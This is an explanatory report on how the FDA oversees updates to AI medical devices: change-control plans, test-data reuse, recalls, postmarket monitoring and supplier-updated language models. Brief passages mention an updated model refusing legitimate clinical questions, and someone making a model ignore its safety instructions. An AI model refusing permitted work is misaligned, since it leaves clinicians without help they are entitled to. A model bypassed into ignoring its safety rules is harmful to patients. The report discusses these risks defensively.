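Feng and colleagues' stricter policies limit errors across the whole series of updates. Under the fixed-budget policy, the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps may not exceed 0.2. Testing each new proposal uses part of this allowance, which the manufacturer gets back when the test drops out of the window. The manufacturer compares the proposal with the oldest approved version first, then with newer ones, and stops at the first failure. The other strict policy also increases the allowance when a new version proves better than an earlier benchmark,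 so a manufacturer with a good record can update its algorithm faster.

The main drawback of stricter testing is that it delays improvements. When the developer kept proposing large improvements, average sensitivity over time was 75.3% with the fixed budget, 77.1% with simple comparison to the last version, and 79.0% with automatic approval. When the developer retrained the same model on growing data, all three policies ended at about 95% or 96%, but the average over time was 82.5% with the fixed budget, 84.0% with comparison to the last version, and 92.2% with automatic approval. Most of the delay in that scenario came from requiring any test at all, and the extra control over repeated errors added little.

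These numbers come from 50 simulated runs per scenario, and a real device is unlikely to match them. But they show that the best policy depends on how good the developer's proposals are, which the regulator doesn't know when it authorises the plan. Feng and colleagues also acknowledged that their two stricter policies could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. They suggested one possible solution, a full expert review every couple of years with automatic approval in between. A PCCP does not require such periodic reviews.

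### When the patients change

The strict policies rely on the patient population staying roughly the same. In one simulation, the ranking of the versions changed over time, so a bad update could look better for a while. The fixed-budget policy, which tested each update carefully, ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original algorithm without updates, because recent data did not reliably predict performance in the next period.

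Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, tried to deal with this by letting the software abstain, for a fixed penalty, and leave the case to a clinician. The method runs a range of approval strategies side by side, from very cautious to very permissive, and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. One of the strategies is to abstain every time, which lets Feng guarantee that the average loss will not exceed the penalty for abstaining plus a chosen margin, provided the population changes by only a limited amount at each step.

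In simulations, repeated statistical tests worked well when the population was stable but badly when it shifted after each approval. A method designed for hostile conditions worked badly when the population was stable. The version of Feng's method that searched over 12 strategies did at least as well as the best fixed strategy in all four settings.

The results on real data were less dramatic. Feng used ten years of intensive care records to predict deaths in hospital, with a model retrained every quarter. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Automatically approving every retrained model brought the average loss down to 0.075, and the new method kept it at around 0.08, about the same as repeated tests. The new method's safeguard slightly reduced performance in a case where it turned out not to be needed.

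This method would be difficult to use under a PCCP, which works with identifiable versions, each of which must meet its criteria before release. The method instead deploys a weighted mixture of versions that sometimes gives no answer. Its guarantee covers only the average over time, so it allows periods of poor performance. The manufacturer also needs the true outcome for a fresh sample of patients at every step.

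### Reusing the same test data

Collecting thousands of new cases for every update is expensive, so manufacturers have a strong incentive to reuse a test set. The FDA's guidance allows this with precautions. Keeping the images and records secret is not enough, because manufacturers can still learn about the test set from which versions passed and which failed.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) measured the problem in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* by simulating a developer who deliberately looked for changes that scored well on one reusable test set of 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change had passed. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA, though the paper doesn't represent the agency's position.

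With an ordinary test at the 10% level each time, at least one inferior update passed in 75% of the simulations. The tests indicated that the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients with the condition above those without, had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. Most manufacturers don't try to manipulate their tests, but a team that keeps whatever change scores best can do something similar unintentionally.

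The obvious correction is to make each test stricter, but the required strictness rises quickly with the number of rounds. The developer's next update can depend on whether the last one passed or failed, so 15 rounds of testing create 32,767 possible tests. Dividing a 10% error rate equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each. In a simulation where most updates were improvements, only two passed on average under this correction.

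The paper's best method raised that to 5.5, and the final model's AUC was 0.80 instead of 0.75. The method does this by passing on the unused error allowance after each success and taking into account that successive versions of a model are usually very similar. The developer also has to specify in advance an exact procedure for producing hypothetical updates, including the data and settings. Manufacturers with a PCCP have already done some of this work, since the modification protocol describes how they will retrain the model.

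Choosing among many candidates causes the same problem within a single update. Zhang and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the limit. When the developer could release any candidate that passed and didn't correct for the number of tests, at least one passed 97.5% of the time. Dividing the allowed error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

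Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found the effect in real datasets as well as simulated ones. The study examined a common rule in software development: accept any change that improves the score on validation data, even if the developer used the same data to choose the change. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were false improvements, meaning they performed the same or worse on data held out from the start. The share was between 38% and 64% among updates that gained half a point or less, and at most 4% among those that gained more than two points.

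Sunaryono's alternative selects an update on one part of the data and tests it on another, rotating the parts. It accepts the update only if the lower bound of the gain exceeds a margin. This reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. On the study's 12 clinical tasks, the share fell from 20% to zero, but those tasks came from only six sources and the evaluation was retrospective. The FDA already expects manufacturers to keep test data separate from development, so the naive rule wouldn't satisfy its guidance. The results are more useful as a warning about tiny gains, which are typical of well-developed products.

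### Many measures and small subgroups

In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers which high-risk subgroups they will evaluate and how they will make sure that a gain in one measure doesn't hide a loss in another. Adding measures makes a test harder to pass if an update must improve on all of them, but easier if it only has to improve on one. If one is enough, a useless update tested on ten unrelated measures, each at the 5% level, has about a 40% chance of passing.

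If an update has to pass in every subgroup, the manufacturer doesn't need a correction for the number of subgroups. Zhang and colleagues explain that, to be accepted, a harmful version would have to pass in the subgroup it harms, and the chance of that is already at most 5%. But good updates can fail too. If a good update has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten subgroups, and the results are independent, it has only an 11% chance of passing in all of them. In experiments on public digits data, no update passed, even when average accuracy had improved, because there was too little test data.

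The earlier example has the same problem. Suppose the manufacturer has collected 5,300 cases per version, and a tenth of them are patients over 85. With 530 cases per version in this group, the update would narrowly fail the three-point test even if both versions scored exactly 90%. The manufacturer can recruit more patients over 85, test both versions on the same patients, or ask for a wider margin. A wider margin is the cheapest choice, but it allows a larger drop in performance for a group that may already be at higher risk.

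None of this protects a subgroup that nobody thought to define. For example, an update might do worse only on patients with a certain implant and still pass every test because the manufacturer never analysed those patients separately.

### How far reviewers look inside the model

The FDA does ask about the model itself. An appendix to the December 2024 guidance lists questions that a plan may need to address. Those on retraining cover changes to the architecture, data preprocessing, a limited set of coefficients and the loss function, which is the quantity that training is designed to minimise. If the manufacturer retrains only part of the model, the FDA wants a plan to ensure that other functions are unaffected. It also asks how the manufacturer will detect and limit overfitting, where a model learns accidental details of its training data.

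These questions concern how the manufacturer builds the model. The appendix's questions about performance evaluation cover measures, difficult cases, sample size, missing data and acceptance criteria. A manufacturer could answer every question on the list without examining what the trained model represents internally or how its activations differ from those of the previous version. Release depends on measured performance and the process controls around it.

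There is a reasonable case for judging an algorithm by its performance alone, because what matters to a patient with a brain bleed is whether the software detects it. Feng and colleagues, whose approval policies treat a simple formula and a large neural network the same way, compare this to drug regulation, where a drug can be approved for its effects even if nobody fully understands how it works.

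The weakness of performance testing is that its results can differ from clinical benefit, as Martin Haimerl argued in a paper for Christ and Quint's symposium volume *Artificial Intelligence Research Impact on Key Industries* (2020). Software that outlines organs on a scan, for example, is usually scored on the average distance between its outline and the correct one. That score may improve even as the outline gets worse beside an important blood vessel, where an error is most dangerous. Haimerl also pointed out that the usability standard for medical devices calls for final testing with the finished version or an equivalent one. A plan that relies on user tests of an earlier version may miss changes in how staff respond to the updated one.

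The reference standard, meaning the answers a test set treats as correct, can also contain errors. The FDA asks whether these errors are independent of the software's errors. If the radiologists who label the test images tend to overlook faint fractures, and the model learned from similar radiologists' labels, the test will count the model's misses as correct.

The same concern applies when a language model does the grading. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices applies the agency's expectations for independent adjudicators to language models used as adjudicators, and suggests that manufacturers could rerun benchmarks on modified devices. The FDA has not said what evidence it would need for an update selected by a language model grader, and the article proposes an independent clinical evaluation.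 Rerunning benchmarks and conducting a clinical evaluation would both add evidence about behaviour, but neither involves the model's internals.

Some manufacturers submit explanations of their models' outputs, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 519 public FDA summaries of AI devices cleared from 2021 to 2025. Only 18 (3.5%) described an explanation method, usually a saliency map or a highlighted region, and the share did not exceed 5.5% in any year. The summaries leave out much of what manufacturers send to the FDA, so reviewers may have seen more explanations. But 299 of the same summaries contained evidence of robustness, such as repeatability tests, which suggests that manufacturers consider explanations much less important to their case than robustness.

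Research on medical AI has a similar gap. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a systematic review, found that 15 of 20 studies did not mention explainability. Three used explanations only during development, and two showed them to users. None tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or made different decisions because of them. *Multimodal AI in high-grade serous ovarian cancer*, another review, cites work that treats explainability as a prerequisite for regulatory approval. That view is hard to reconcile with the FDA summaries unless nearly all manufacturers provide explanations but leave them out of the public record.

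Explanations are less useful for assessing updates because a change in the explanation does not reliably mean a change in the model's behaviour. *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification*, a review of colorectal cancer research, warns that explanations produced after training may be unstable across model updates and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. If the highlighted area moves from a tumour to the edge of the image after retraining, the model may have learned a bad shortcut, or the explanation method may have represented similar behaviour differently.

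Even a real internal difference may not matter for performance. The ovarian cancer review describes a comparison in which models focused on different areas of tissue but made similar predictions. Rejecting an update because of such a difference might block a good product, but ignoring the difference might mean missing a shortcut that fails at another hospital. Testing both versions on images from other hospitals would help settle the question, and a saliency map could at least suggest which images to include. Comparing the versions' features instead of highlighted pixels might give better suggestions, but the FDA's guidance doesn't require either method for release.

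## What happens after an updated device is in use?

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulating AI Adaptation* that only about 2% of AI devices have reported retraining on new data. They collected 567 FDA authorisations of AI devices up to July 2023 and looked up the predicate for each one. They treated an authorisation as an update of its predicate if both devices came from the same manufacturer, had the same FDA product code and used AI. This left 416 separate devices, 101 of which had at least one update.

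Only six of the 101 reported retraining on new data. Manufacturers more often added features they could advertise. In 55 cases they added a new task, such as finding fractures in ankles and elbows as well as wrists, and in 21 they extended the device to new kinds of input.

The true number of retrained models is probably higher. Manufacturers of another 22 devices reported a change to the model but described it only vaguely, for example as "additional algorithmic enhancements". The method also misses updates that manufacturers did not submit to the FDA because they judged the effect insignificant or because a PCCP covered the change.

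Wu and colleagues also tested how retraining affects models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They trained one model at each of three American hospitals and tested it at the other two. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 images from the new hospital and tested it again at both the new hospital and the original one. The model from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.645 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing) at Beth Israel in Boston. Retraining on Beth Israel's images raised this to 0.883, but the model's AUC on NIH images fell from 0.835 to 0.691. On average across all six pairings, retraining raised the AUC by 0.075 at the new hospital and lowered it by 0.176 at the original one.

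This is catastrophic forgetting, and the experiment used a plain form of fine-tuning that does nothing to prevent it. A careful manufacturer would probably use methods that González and colleagues describe, which mix some of the old cases into later training. Still, the experiment shows that the same update can help one hospital and harm another.

### How many devices have a plan

Counts of PCCPs vary because some cover all devices and others only AI. In the summer of 2025, a news item that ran alongside Medtech Insight's *Global 'Essential Principles' Of Safety And Performance* reported about 107 devices of all kinds with PCCPs. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data up to April 2026, found 170. Of these, 34 were radiology AI devices, 22 of which were cleared in 2025.

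Plans are still uncommon among AI devices. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, the researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and could not say what was holding manufacturers back. The count of plans is also uncertain, since the preprint found that the FDA's database did not match the device's public summary for nine of the 34 radiology devices.

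There seems to be no public count of the updates manufacturers have made under these plans. The FDA may not know either, because the records of most updates stay in the manufacturers' own files.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) is a rare public account of one such update. Its authors include staff of the manufacturer, IMVARIA. The company's software, Fibresolve, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and uses the old model when that information is missing.

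IMVARIA ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Of the 83 who had the disease, the old version found 34 (a sensitivity of 41%) and the new one found 37, while specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The differences were too small to show that the new version was better, but it passed a non-inferiority test on both measures with a margin of ten percentage points. That margin is wide, because a ten-point drop in sensitivity would mean missing about a quarter of the cases the old version found. Data from the same patients had also supported the original authorisation, and their records came from collections assembled between 2005 and 2018. The test therefore compares the two versions fairly but is weak evidence of how either performs on today's patients.

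### What the manufacturer must report

A manufacturer must tell the FDA when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report, or five working days if it needs to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

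*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Most of the reports concerned two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. These products weren't necessarily the most dangerous. Their manufacturers may have been unusually diligent about reporting, and MAUDE doesn't record how often devices are used, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it.

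The reports also contain little information about causes. Two recorded a death, but the person who contacted the company did not suggest in either case that the device was responsible. In another case, a patient received a negative result from a heart scan analysis and later developed serious chest pain. The manufacturer, HeartFlow, reported an injury, then traced the wrong result to a human analyst's mistake.

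All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. A missing date is a particular problem for updated devices because an investigator may not be able to tell which version was running. Some devices must carry a unique identifier that changes with each new version, which would help if the report included it. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* explains that finding the relevant reports is also laborious, partly because the naming system for devices has no codes for AI.

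Manufacturers of PMA devices also send the FDA periodic reports, usually once a year, that identify changes to the device. These reports should include updates made under a PCCP. But very few AI devices have a PMA, and 510(k) devices have no equivalent report.

### Recalls and corrections

A manufacturer must also notify the FDA when it corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health. Both actions count as recalls, so a recalled device may stay in the hospital and receive a software patch. A new version can therefore cause a recall or correct the problem that led to one.

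The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 recalled devices among 903, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall. The two studies covered similar periods, so the difference between 60 and 43 probably comes from how they matched recalls to devices.

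Recalls affected 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but this difference became much less certain once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. Recalls were more strongly associated with hardware, affecting 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of standalone software. Some recalls may therefore have had little to do with the AI.

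Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers went on to recall, so anyone relying on those sources would have seen no sign of trouble with those devices. They searched by manufacturer and device name, which may have missed some reports. The study counted devices rather than software versions, so it can't show how often an update caused the problem.

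### What stays in the manufacturer's files

The rest of the evidence stays with the manufacturer unless the FDA asks for it or sends an inspector. This evidence includes the test results for an update made under a PCCP, the manufacturer's reasons for concluding that the update followed the plan, and complaints about errors not serious enough to report.

FDA inspectors switched to a new procedure on 2 February 2026, the day the new quality rule took effect, according to the agency's *Quality and Compliance (Medical Devices)* page. Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026) explains that change control is now one of six main areas inspectors cover, and that they also check the manufacturer's adverse event and recall reporting. A manufacturer can face enforcement action if it fails to assess the risks of a change before making it, or ignores information from users when it manages risk.

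In most inspections, however, the investigator has to examine only one element of each area, chosen for its potential effect on patients. A company with many products could pass an inspection without anyone opening the file on a particular update.

Inspectors can now also read internal audits, supplier audits and records of management reviews. The FDA previously didn't inspect these records because it wanted companies to be candid, according to King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live*. The records might reveal a bad update, but a company that expects the FDA to read its audits has a reason to keep its worst findings out of them.

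| Record | When the FDA sees it |
|---|---|
| Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | Within 30 days, or five working days if urgent |
| Correction or removal to reduce a health risk | When the manufacturer reports it |
| Changes to a PMA device | In a periodic report, usually yearly |
| Update to a 510(k) device under a PCCP | In summary, if the manufacturer makes a later submission; in full, only if an inspector asks |
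| Complaints below the reporting threshold | If an inspector asks |
| Internal audits and management reviews | If an inspector asks (since February 2026) |
| Routine measurements of accuracy | Usually only if an inspector asks, and only if the manufacturer makes them |

### Monitoring and rollback plans

A PCCP lets the FDA and the manufacturer agree on better monitoring before the first update. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA says it expects manufacturers to track safety and performance as they make changes, and asks them to describe how in the modification protocol. Its suggested questions go well beyond the legal reporting duties. They include how the manufacturer will track adverse events separately for each update, notice a decline in performance for one group of patients, and record misdiagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events.

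These are recommendations, and a manufacturer may argue that its device doesn't need a plan for monitoring real-world performance. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices also discusses monitoring for changes in the data.

Outsiders can't easily tell what manufacturers have agreed to. According to the preprint on radiology devices, the public summaries of the 34 devices with a PCCP mention neither continuous performance monitoring nor a preset level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, since public summaries leave out a lot, but a hospital choosing between products can't check.

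Users may not notice that the version has changed. Dabek and colleagues found that, among plans with arrangements for notifying users, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 33% included a notice in the software itself. A doctor who doesn't know about an update is unlikely to mention it when reporting a problem.

The FDA also asks about criteria for rolling back an update. To return devices to an earlier version quickly, the manufacturer needs to decide in advance how bad the results must be to justify a rollback, and keep a copy of the old version that still runs on current equipment. Because a rollback doesn't reverse treatment decisions already made, the manufacturer also needs a record of which version produced each result, so that it can find patients whose scans may need to be reviewed again.

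Returning to the old version may not be safe at every hospital. In the X-ray experiment, rolling back the update would have restored the model's performance at NIH but undone the improvement at Beth Israel. Rolling back only at NIH would have been better, but the manufacturer would then have two versions to monitor, and its plan would need to allow for different versions at different hospitals.

### Why harm reports miss a gradual decline

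Suppose 100 hospitals use software that looks for brain bleeds, and each hospital sees ten bleeds a year. An update lowers the software's sensitivity from 90% to 85%. Across all the hospitals, missed bleeds rise from 100 a year to 150, but the average per hospital rises only from 1 to 1.5. No doctor could recognise such a small increase as a malfunction, and each additional miss looks like the ones the software already made.

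Babic and colleagues give a similar example with probabilities. If a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device hasn't necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the estimate is far too high. This error can be seen only by looking at the whole group, and MAUDE collects reports about individual events. Doctors may also respond to a poor tool by ignoring it, which gives nobody a reason to file a report.

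*AEGIS*, a 2026 paper that proposes a monitoring system for adaptive medical AI, concludes that MAUDE cannot capture gradual degradation because such degradation is not a reportable event. This is slightly too strong, since a missed bleed that contributes to a death may be reportable. Some of the 50 extra misses could therefore reach the FDA, but they would arrive as isolated events, perhaps without dates, and the database would not show how many scans the software had read.

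### Measuring performance in use

The manufacturer can instead measure accuracy routinely by taking a sample of recent cases, establishing each patient's true condition, and calculating sensitivity and specificity for each version and hospital. This requires a record of which version handled each case, which is easier to keep when the manufacturer controls the model than when another company supplies and updates it.

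In the brain bleed example, the manufacturer would need about 250 confirmed bleeds for an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 90% to 85% with a one-sided 5% test. A single hospital would take 25 years to collect them, but all 100 hospitals together would take three months. Individual hospitals therefore can't be expected to detect a small decline.

Pooling the data can hide a problem that affects only one hospital, like the loss at NIH in the X-ray experiment. Larger declines are easier to detect, though. If sensitivity at one hospital fell to 70%, about 20 bleeds would give roughly the same chance of detecting it. The hospital would still take two years to see that many, and it would miss about six of them instead of two.

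Finding out whether each patient in the sample has the condition is expensive, so manufacturers may prefer signals that don't require it, such as the share of patients the software flags, but these can be misleading. If 10% of patients have a condition, software with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 27% of them. If sensitivity falls to 85%, it flags 26.5%. If sensitivity and specificity stay at their original levels but the share of patients with the condition rises to 15%, it flags 30.5%. A change in the flag rate is a good reason to check the software, but a stable rate doesn't show that the software is still accurate.

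On 30 September 2025, the FDA began asking companies and hospitals how they handle these problems (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. The agency asked what people measure, where they get the data, how they divide the work between experts and automated tools, and what makes them investigate further. It was especially interested in methods already in use at scale. The document sets no policy, and its questions are so basic that they suggest no accepted standard existed.

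González and colleagues point out that no rule defines when a manufacturer should update a model or who should notice that its performance has become unreliable. They want manufacturers to decide before approval which performance measures to use, how much each one matters and how large a change must be to count as meaningful. They also want a procedure for cases where a new version is better for some patients and worse for others.

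Babic and colleagues suggest quarterly reports to the FDA whenever a manufacturer has significantly updated its training data or the conditions of use have changed substantially, along with performance checks. The FDA would then at least learn which devices had changed and when, but it would not learn of changes the manufacturer had missed.

In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman (2025) proposes limiting additional monitoring to devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm, and relying on the existing system for the rest. That would save money on low-risk products. But retraining can make a device less predictable, so the manufacturer would need to reconsider after each update whether the device needs additional monitoring.

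It is also unclear whether the FDA has the legal power to require all this. Congress has told the agency to report any changes to the law it would need to oversee the performance of AI devices after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some participants in the debate think its current powers are enough. The FDA's device centre lists new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance among its 2026 priorities, but Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes them as still to come.

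## What if a device runs on a general-purpose model that another company updates?

A PCCP assumes that the manufacturer controls the algorithm and decides when to change it. That often isn't true of a product built on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that companies can adapt to many tasks. The device maker may send text to a model on another company's servers and get text back.

A device maker might sell a diagnostic assistant for emergency departments. A doctor enters the patient's symptoms and test results. The device maker's software adds its own instructions (the prompt) and passages from clinical guidelines, then sends everything to a supplier's language model. The software checks the reply against safety rules and shows the doctor a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The device maker tested all of this with the model version that was current at the time.

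A year later, the supplier retires that version. The replacement may well be better at medicine overall, but it might list fewer rare diseases, refuse questions about overdoses, or format its answers in a way the safety rules don't recognise. The device maker has no access to the weights and doesn't know what data the supplier used, so it has to run the new version to find out what changed, or rely on what the supplier publishes. If the supplier changes the model without changing its name, the device maker may not know that it changed.

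It is unclear how many authorised devices are in this position. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. But Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, says in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, uses a language model. These statements may both be true, because Innolitics also says that UpDoc's conversational interface sits on top of a deterministic protocol, so the FDA may not count the product as generative AI. Some cases may also be hard to find in public records, because manufacturers describe new architectures as ordinary "deep learning" to make substantial equivalence easier to show, according to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*.

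### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026, with comments due by 19 October. It is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. In it, the FDA proposes no policy changes and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

Many people had expected the FDA to issue draft guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and formal policy could still be years away. The first PCCPs appeared as early as 2020, long before the guidance on them. Manufacturers may again learn from individual authorisations what the agency accepts before it publishes any rules.

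The FDA suggests judging the risk of a generative AI function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The four levels of independence are giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on adjusting insulin is high risk even though the software only provides information. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives another FDA example, in which prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

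A supplier's update could move a device along the first axis without the device maker changing anything. For example, the old model might write "heart attack is possible" and the new one "treat as a heart attack now". The FDA looks at the substance of an output, and it thinks that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an answer less directive. It also wants to judge conversations as a whole, since they may start with general information and end with instructions. A device maker that tested only single questions could miss such a change.

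The boundaries between the positions are vague, which makes it hard to decide whether an update has crossed one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and foundation model providers, supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also worries that describing a device slightly differently could greatly change how it is regulated. Covington points out that the FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to existing device risk classes.

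### Retesting the whole device

Tests of medical software usually cover a representative sample of its inputs. The FDA thinks this may be impractical for generative AI because the range of possible inputs is so large. It is considering an approach loosely based on how doctors qualify, in which benchmark tests are followed by confirmation in clinical conditions. The manufacturer would test the finished device "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to the FDA paper quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). A supplier's test scores would therefore not be enough, because the prompt, the guidelines and the safety rules all affect what the doctor sees.

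The FDA lists ten things that benchmarks could measure, and a supplier's update could easily affect several of them. One is whether the device stays within its scope, where refusing legitimate questions also counts as a failure. Others are whether it answers consistently when someone repeats or rephrases a question, and whether it is overconfident about disputed or outdated information.

Options for clinical confirmation range from running the device on past patients' data to a prospective clinical study. One option, shadow deployment, seems especially useful for updates. The device runs in a hospital, but its outputs don't affect care. A device maker could run a new version this way while doctors continue to use the old one.

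The original benchmark results would serve as a baseline. After a change to the model, the prompt or another component, the manufacturer could rerun the same tests, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). But if the benchmark is public, its questions may have entered the new model's training data, which the manufacturer can't check. The score could rise with no benefit to patients. A private test set is safer, provided the supplier doesn't train on the questions it receives.

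For questions without a single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. If the old version was far better than a typical clinician, the new one could be much worse than the old one and still pass that comparison. The manufacturer would also need to compare the two versions directly, as the FDA already recommends for updates under a PCCP.

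The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of the specific tasks a device performs. This change would make little practical difference to retesting after an update. A harder problem, which Lenz (2026) raises in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is that the FDA does not discuss how to write design requirements for a product with open-ended outputs. Acceptance criteria should come from those requirements, and without such criteria a manufacturer can't show that a new version is still good enough.

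### Why a PCCP fits supplier updates badly

The FDA is considering several ways to control changes to generative AI devices. They range from requiring the manufacturer only to document a change in its quality system to requiring the FDA's authorisation before the manufacturer makes the change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency names PCCPs as one possible mechanism for changes that manufacturers can anticipate.

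Hall Render sees a tension here, because many changes to generative AI are hard to specify in advance. The problem is worse when the change comes from a supplier, because the device maker then controls only some of what goes into the modification protocol:

| Part of the protocol | The device maker retrains its own model | A supplier replaces the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | It describes the training and test data | It can describe only its own test data |
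| Retraining | It sets the method and what triggers retraining | It has no control and may not know the method |
| Performance evaluation | It sets the tests and acceptance criteria | It can do the same, if it gets the new version early enough |
| Update procedures | It decides when to release | It decides only if the old version stays available |

Under a plan, the device maker could still agree, for example, to move to the supplier's next version only after the whole device passes a fixed set of tests. The FDA would then rely almost entirely on those tests, whereas in an ordinary PCCP it can also review how the manufacturer will produce the new model. Since a PCCP can't change a device's intended use, the tests would also have to show that the new model had not changed it.

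The quality rules have a similar gap. Lenz explains that after a device is released, they require verification when the manufacturer changes the design, but a generative AI device may change continuously or drift without any distinct modification. She thinks PCCPs could help and that the rules may also need updating.

### Version pinning and notice

A device maker can protect itself through version pinning, which means staying on one version of the model. It can then test the next version before any patient is affected. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate pinning and notice of changes with their suppliers now. Hall Render also recommends audit rights, service commitments and contingency plans. The FDA has asked what contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to supplier updates, but the discussion paper does not require any.

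Pinning works only while the supplier keeps the old version running. Suppose the supplier gives 90 days' notice of retirement and the new version needs a 510(k). At the median review time of 134 days, the device would lose its model about six weeks before the FDA reached a decision, even if the manufacturer submitted on the first day and needed no time for testing. The manufacturer would have to withdraw the product temporarily or find another supplier, whose model would also need testing.

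An old version may also contain faults that the supplier has fixed in the new one. Before the discussion paper, the CTA, a trade group for technology companies, had warned the FDA that rules designed for physical devices could hinder rapid safety updates. This concern is reasonable because, if someone finds a way to make the model ignore its safety instructions, a device pinned to that version remains vulnerable while the manufacturer tests the replacement.

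A manufacturer can avoid most of these problems by running a model with downloadable weights on its own servers. It can keep the old version indefinitely and could compare its internals with those of a new version, which is impossible for a customer that receives only the model's text output. But the manufacturer must then maintain and secure the model itself, and the best downloadable models are usually somewhat less capable than the best commercial ones.

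In 2024, Innolitics suggested to the FDA that manufacturers rerun a performance test every night if their supplier makes changes without notice. Suppose a device maker uses 500 test cases. The device always gets 400 of them right, but its answers to the other 100 vary, and it gets each of those right half the time. Its score averages 450, and chance typically moves it about five points above or below that. If the manufacturer investigates whenever the score is 435 or lower, it will get a false alarm about once every year and a half. If an update makes the device fail 15 cases that it used to get right every time, the alarm has a slightly better than even chance of going off each night and will almost certainly go off within a week.

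That is faster than waiting for harm reports, but doctors may already have used the changed device for several days. The test also covers only the 500 cases. If none involves a pregnant patient, it can't detect an update that makes the device worse for pregnant patients. If another language model grades the answers, the manufacturer needs to pin the grader as well, or a change in the grader could look like a change in the device.

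### More monitoring in exchange for less evidence

Nightly tests are one way to do the periodic re-benchmarking that the FDA is considering for devices on the market. The agency also suggests that independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and that manufacturers watch for declines in performance caused by changes in patients, data or the underlying model. In return for such monitoring, the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device before authorising it.

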